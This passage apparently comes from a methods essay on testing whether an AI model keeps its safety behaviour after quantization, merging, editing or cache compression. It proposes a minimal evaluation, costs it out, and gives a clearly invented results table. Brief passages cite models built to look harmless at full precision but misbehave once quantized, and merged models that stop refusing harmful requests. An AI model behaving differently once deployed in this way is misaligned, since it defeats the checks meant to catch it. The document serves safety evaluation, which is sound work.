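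The theorem concerns gradient training, so it does not directly cover the rounding done in quantization. The same caution is still reasonable there, because in work by Egashira and colleagues that Kaya cites, models built to look harmless at full precision misbehave once quantized.

### Choosing tests and explaining results

Internal evidence can help a developer decide what to test. An overlap near 0.99 is a good reason to examine or reject a donor model before merging it, but a donor with low overlap should still be tested. AlphaEdit's guarantee can also guide testing. The sampled facts are the inputs least likely to change, so a tester should focus on subjects and harmful requests outside the sample.

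Evidence from model internals can also help explain a change that behavioral tests have already found, particularly if researchers alter the suspected cause and measure behavior again. Ma and colleagues did this with SubSafe-Merge, which removes the part of a task vector that lies in the safety subspace. In the merge with the refusal-removed copy, this lowered Qwen's ASR on plain requests from 46% to 18%, close to the original 20%, without reducing its mathematics score. In the merge with the copy trained to answer harmful requests, the ASR fell only from 47% to 45%. The safety subspace therefore accounts for most of the damage in the first merge and almost none in the second, although the two merges had nearly the same ASR before the removal.

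## A minimal evaluation and what it would cost

Checks of a model's internals can't replace behavioral tests, so anyone who claims that a change preserved a model's safety still has to run some. Several papers give useful advice about parts of this testing, but none sets out a complete test of whether a changed model is as safe as the original.

### Existing recommendations

Beyer and colleagues, Abbas and colleagues, Kaya, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* all recommend reporting a measure of uncertainty with each safety result. Most also recommend or include human checks of the automated labels.

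The papers differ on how to generate replies. Beyer and colleagues recommend sampling several replies per prompt at realistic settings, because a model can look safe when it always picks the most likely token and still give harmful answers fairly often in use. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* recommends testing every setting users can reach, including extreme combinations. Kaya and Abbas and colleagues mostly took one reply per prompt and always picked the most likely token.

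Sampling is more realistic, but it adds noise. With 400 prompts and a 5-point margin, an unchanged build has an 87% chance of passing an equivalence test at 10% churn, but only a 52% chance at 18% churn, which is within the range Kaya measured under sampling. A sensible compromise is to use the released model's default settings and plan for more prompts.

The sources also disagree about what to repeat. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* recommends several training runs despite the cost, and suggests that reviewers weigh five runs of one model against single runs of five models. This is good advice for a method that involves training. OpenAI charged $37.95 in 2025 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini once on one of the paper's datasets, so five runs would have cost about $190. Kaya advises testing each build against its original. Simple rounding has no training run to repeat,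 and it produces the same build every time.

Beyer and colleagues ask for scoring by several popular judges. Abbas and colleagues, who are stricter, warn that two scoring tools can agree on the direction of a change but not its size, and they recommend including the tool's error in the estimated effect. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* proposes also grading how harmful each reply is. Its judge counted two models as fulfilling a request for insults, but a separate tool rated one model's reply 0.04 for toxicity and the other's 0.90.

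Beyer and colleagues also advise against testing on an improvised subset of a benchmark, and Kaya's study illustrates the risk. Kaya built a 16-bit copy that should have behaved almost exactly like the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B. On the first 150 prompts, the copy shifted by 0.7 points and the 4-bit build by 4.7, but on all 562 prompts, the shifts were 4.8 and 6.2.

Official guidance covers little of this. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators to define what they are measuring in advance, because the definition limits what they can later claim. But it excludes refusal tests, jailbreak tests and tests of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, which are needed to support a claim that safety survived a change.

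### A proposed minimum

The list below is a proposal that combines this advice with the evidence from earlier sections. It is not an established standard.

- The original model, the modified build and a null build answer identical prompts with identical settings. Without the null build, nobody can tell how many labels would have changed anyway.
- The prompts include about 400 plain harmful requests. These can reveal a direct loss of refusal that a jailbreak test misses because the original was already easy to jailbreak.
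- Another 400 are jailbreak-style prompts that nobody used to develop the method. A build with weakened refusal may still refuse every plain request.
- Several hundred are harmless, and some of these look like jailbreaks. They separate a build that recognises harm from one that refuses more of everything.
- Two or three tests cover held-out harms that the intervention could plausibly affect. Refusal results provide no evidence about bias, privacy or invented answers.
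- A further test measures capability and checks for incoherent replies. A broken model can look safe because it no longer gives useful answers of any kind.
- Two different scoring tools label the replies, and people label a sample from both models without knowing which model wrote which reply. The tools may make different errors on the two models, which can create a false change or hide a real one.
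- The researchers write down a margin for each test before they see any results. If they chose it afterwards, they could always make it wide enough for the build to pass.

Llama's standard chat template inserts the current date, so Kaya had to set a fixed date to keep the prompts identical across runs. The coherence check can also reveal failures that don't appear in a refusal count. In Kaya's study, one 4-bit format made Qwen2.5-3B invent the user's next message in 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts.

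Researchers should give a reason for each margin. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tested how the software around a model affects its safety scores, used a margin of 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. It also reported results for margins of 1, 3 and 5 points, so readers who disagree with the choice can use another.

The minimal evaluation leaves out adaptive attacks because they require far more resources. A paper that claims a modified model is as hard to jailbreak as the original still needs them, with equal effort spent attacking both models.

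### The cost for one 4-bit build

Suppose a researcher has compressed a 3-billion-parameter chat model to 4 bits. The evaluation uses 400 plain harmful requests, 400 jailbreak-style ones, and the 460 harmless prompts from XSTest and WildJailbreak that Kaya used. It also includes 300 questions that the supplied text doesn't answer, 300 open-ended questions that may produce stereotypes, and 300 capability questions with known answers. Running all 2,160 prompts on three builds produces 6,480 replies.

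If replies average 250 tokens, the builds must generate 1.62 million tokens, which would take 15 hours on a laptop that produces 30 tokens per second. The capability answers can be checked against known answers, which leaves 5,580 replies for the two scoring tools. If both tools are AI judges and each takes five seconds per reply, scoring takes another 15.5 hours. The total is about 31 hours, mostly unattended. For comparison, Kaya's whole study took about 108 hours on one computer with 16 GB of memory, though its replies were shorter.

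A server that processes many requests at once could be much faster. At 1,000 tokens per second and ten judgments per second, generation and scoring would take about 46 minutes. The researcher would need to use the same batches for every build, or check that batching doesn't affect the results.

Labeling takes more of people's time. If the main judge's label differs between the original and the 4-bit build on 10% of the prompts in the five safety tests, that gives 186 pairs of replies to label. Adding 40 pairs with matching labels from each test brings the total to 386 pairs, or 772 replies. At one minute per reply, each annotator needs about 13 hours, so two need about 26 hours, plus some time to write the rules and settle disagreements.

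Even this much labeling gives only a rough check on the judge. Suppose the true labels differ on 5% of the pairs that the judge labels alike. If humans label 40 of those pairs in a 400-prompt test, sampling error from these pairs alone would add about ±5.2 points to a 90% interval. A researcher who can't label more should say that the result holds according to the judge's labels and report the human estimate next to it.

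### Reporting the results

Here are invented results for the 4-bit build. The researcher set a margin of 3 points for plain harmful requests, because the original rarely complies with them, and 5 points for everything else. A positive shift always means the build did worse than the original.

| Test | Original | 4-bit | Shift in points (90% interval) | Churn | Null build's churn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
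| Harmful answers, plain requests | 3.0% | 4.0% | +1.0 (−0.4 to +2.4) | 3.0% | 2.5% | Within margin |
| Harmful answers, jailbreak-style | 40.0% | 42.5% | +2.5 (−0.5 to +5.5) | 13.5% | 9.0% | Inconclusive |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 15.0% | 15.9% | +0.9 (−1.4 to +3.1) | 8.7% | 6.1% | Within margin |
| Answers the text doesn't support | 18.0% | 19.0% | +1.0 (−1.8 to +3.8) | 9.0% | 7.0% | Within margin |
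| Stereotyped answers | 20.0% | 31.0% | +11.0 (+7.5 to +14.5) | 15.0% | 12.0% | Worse |
| Wrong answers, capability | 30.0% | 31.0% | +1.0 (−2.4 to +4.4) | 13.0% | 10.0% | Within margin |

The jailbreak result is compatible with both no change and a loss of more than 5 points, so the paper should report the interval and call the result inconclusive. It should not say that jailbreak resistance was preserved or that the build is easier to jailbreak.

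Singh lists three options for a researcher whose sample is too small: test more prompts, widen the margin and report the new one, or report the difference without calling the models equivalent. Widening the margin is reasonable only before anyone has seen the results. Testing more prompts also needs planning, because a researcher who keeps adding prompts until the build passes will approve too many bad builds. If the true shift is 2.5 points, a new test would need about 1,330 prompts for an 80% chance of passing. Singh plans a version of the test that lets researchers add prompts as they go, but has no results for it yet.

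An unchanged build with the same churn as the null build would pass all five safety tests only about half the time, assuming the tests are independent. It would be least likely to pass the stereotype test, with a 61% chance. A build that misses one margin is therefore not necessarily less safe, and a researcher who wants to make a claim about all five harms should use more prompts.

The researcher should also release the label for every prompt, as Singh recommends, so that others can check the intervals or apply a different margin. This doesn't require publishing dangerous text. Kaya released the labels with prompt numbers and withheld the replies.

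### Merges, edits and compressed caches

For a merge, the original should be the aligned model that people would otherwise use. The models that contribute skills need testing too, because one of them may no longer refuse harmful requests. With two such models, the evaluation covers five models and produces 10,800 replies. Some harmless prompts should be about the new skill's subject, such as medicine, because the merged model may refuse legitimate questions there. An 8-bit copy of the original can serve as the null build if its results show no shift.

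Evaluators should test an edited model after as many edits as its users are likely to make, since damage can appear only after thousands of edits. The order of the edits also affected the size of the loss in Anand's experiments, so evaluators should try several orders before making a claim about an editing method. One held-out test should use misleading documents. A random weight change of the same size is a reasonable control, because it did almost no harm in Anand's main test.

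When a cache compression method discards entries, short prompts may still fit in the cache completely, so the test would compare two nearly identical systems. Adding the same 2,048 tokens of filler to every prompt solves this, but the builds must then process about 13 million more tokens. The test should run in the software that users will get, and should check whether the model still follows and protects the developer's instructions. Xu and colleagues included 541 prompts with formatting instructions that a program can check.

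The same study excluded prompts from its own small test suite if the uncompressed model answered them ambiguously or inconsistently. This makes individual changes easier to interpret. But a retention test should keep such prompts, because the model is close to changing its answers to them, so they are the most likely to reveal a loss.

### Objections to the burden

A methods paper may compare dozens of builds, too many to reasonably expect a full evaluation of each. Researchers can reuse the replies from the original and the null build, so each further build adds 2,160 replies plus the labeling. They could fully test the one or two builds they recommend and screen the rest for warning signs with a quick check such as Kadadekar's screening index.

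The computing needed to test one build is in proportion to what methods papers already do. MMLU alone has 14,042 questions, although each multiple-choice answer takes much less computing than a written reply. The toolkit by Hossain and colleagues reduces the work by running a set of models through all the chosen tests with one command, though researchers would have to add an over-refusal test.

Skipping the work can also create more work for other people. Beyer and colleagues point out that small, improvised prompt samples save one team computing but force later researchers to rerun the earlier methods, so the field uses more computing overall. They want reviewers to reject papers that ignore good practice, and conferences to adopt mandatory guidelines for each subfield. Such a rule for safety retention should apply only to papers that claim their method preserves safety. A team without time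 for these tests can state that it did not test safety.

Labeling is the hardest part of the evaluation to justify, since 26 hours is a lot for a small team. A team could label fewer replies and make a weaker claim, but it should still check at least the 100 or so outputs that Beyer and colleagues recommend.

Another objection is that benchmarks become less reliable as developers train models on published prompts. This is a serious problem for claims about absolute safety, but it matters less when comparing a model with its compressed copy, because both have seen the same prompts. Abbas and colleagues note that this exposure would bias the comparison only if quantization changed how the model answers prompts it has memorised. Fine-tuning is riskier, because the new training data may contain test prompts that only the changed model has seen.

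Old prompts can also become too easy, so researchers should check the original model's rate on them before testing the changed one. Beyer and colleagues suggest releasing new held-out prompts at regular intervals, such as quarterly. A standard for claims that safety survives a change should therefore specify the kinds of prompts and the number of each, but allow the prompts themselves to change.

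Testing should not be left to deployers alone. They know how they will use the model and should test their own systems, but many are poorly placed to test whether it has retained its safety. They may not have the original model, or enough memory to run it. Safety prompts can also lead a commercial provider to flag an account. During the experiments for *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, OpenAI warned the researchers that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of benchmark questions on that subject, and they had to drop ten prompts.

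A method's developers usually have both the original and changed models running. If they test once and release the prompts, code and labels, deployers can repeat the tests with their own settings and add the harms that matter for their product. This takes much less work than having every deployer design an evaluation.

### Matching the claim to the tests

Of the 16 capability claims Singh audited, ten used only words such as "negligible" or "matches", and the other six cited a measured result. Singh praises the SpinQuant and QuIP# papers for reporting the change in accuracy without calling the models equivalent. Safety papers can do the same when their evidence is limited.

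The table proposes a scale of claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "We did not test safety" | None |
| "No large drop on this prompt set" | Both models on the same prompts, with an interval that excludes a drop of a stated size |
| "Refusal of plain harmful requests preserved within this margin" | A margin fixed in advance, a passed equivalence test, a null build and a human check of the labels |
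| "Refusal behavior preserved within these margins" | Passed tests on plain harmful, jailbreak-style and harmless prompts |
| "Safety preserved within this margin on these harms" | The full minimum, with every test passed |
| "As hard to jailbreak as the original" | Adaptive attacks with equal effort on both models, and enough prompts for an equivalence test |
| "This method preserves safety" | The full minimum on several models, with repeated runs of any step that involves chance |

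The results for the invented 4-bit build support the third claim, as long as the human labels don't contradict the judge's. The researcher could also claim that the rates of unsupported answers and of refusals of harmless requests stayed within 5 points of the original model's. The researcher can't make the broader claim about refusal behavior, because the jailbreak result was inconclusive. The rise in stereotyped answers belongs in the abstract alongside the good results.
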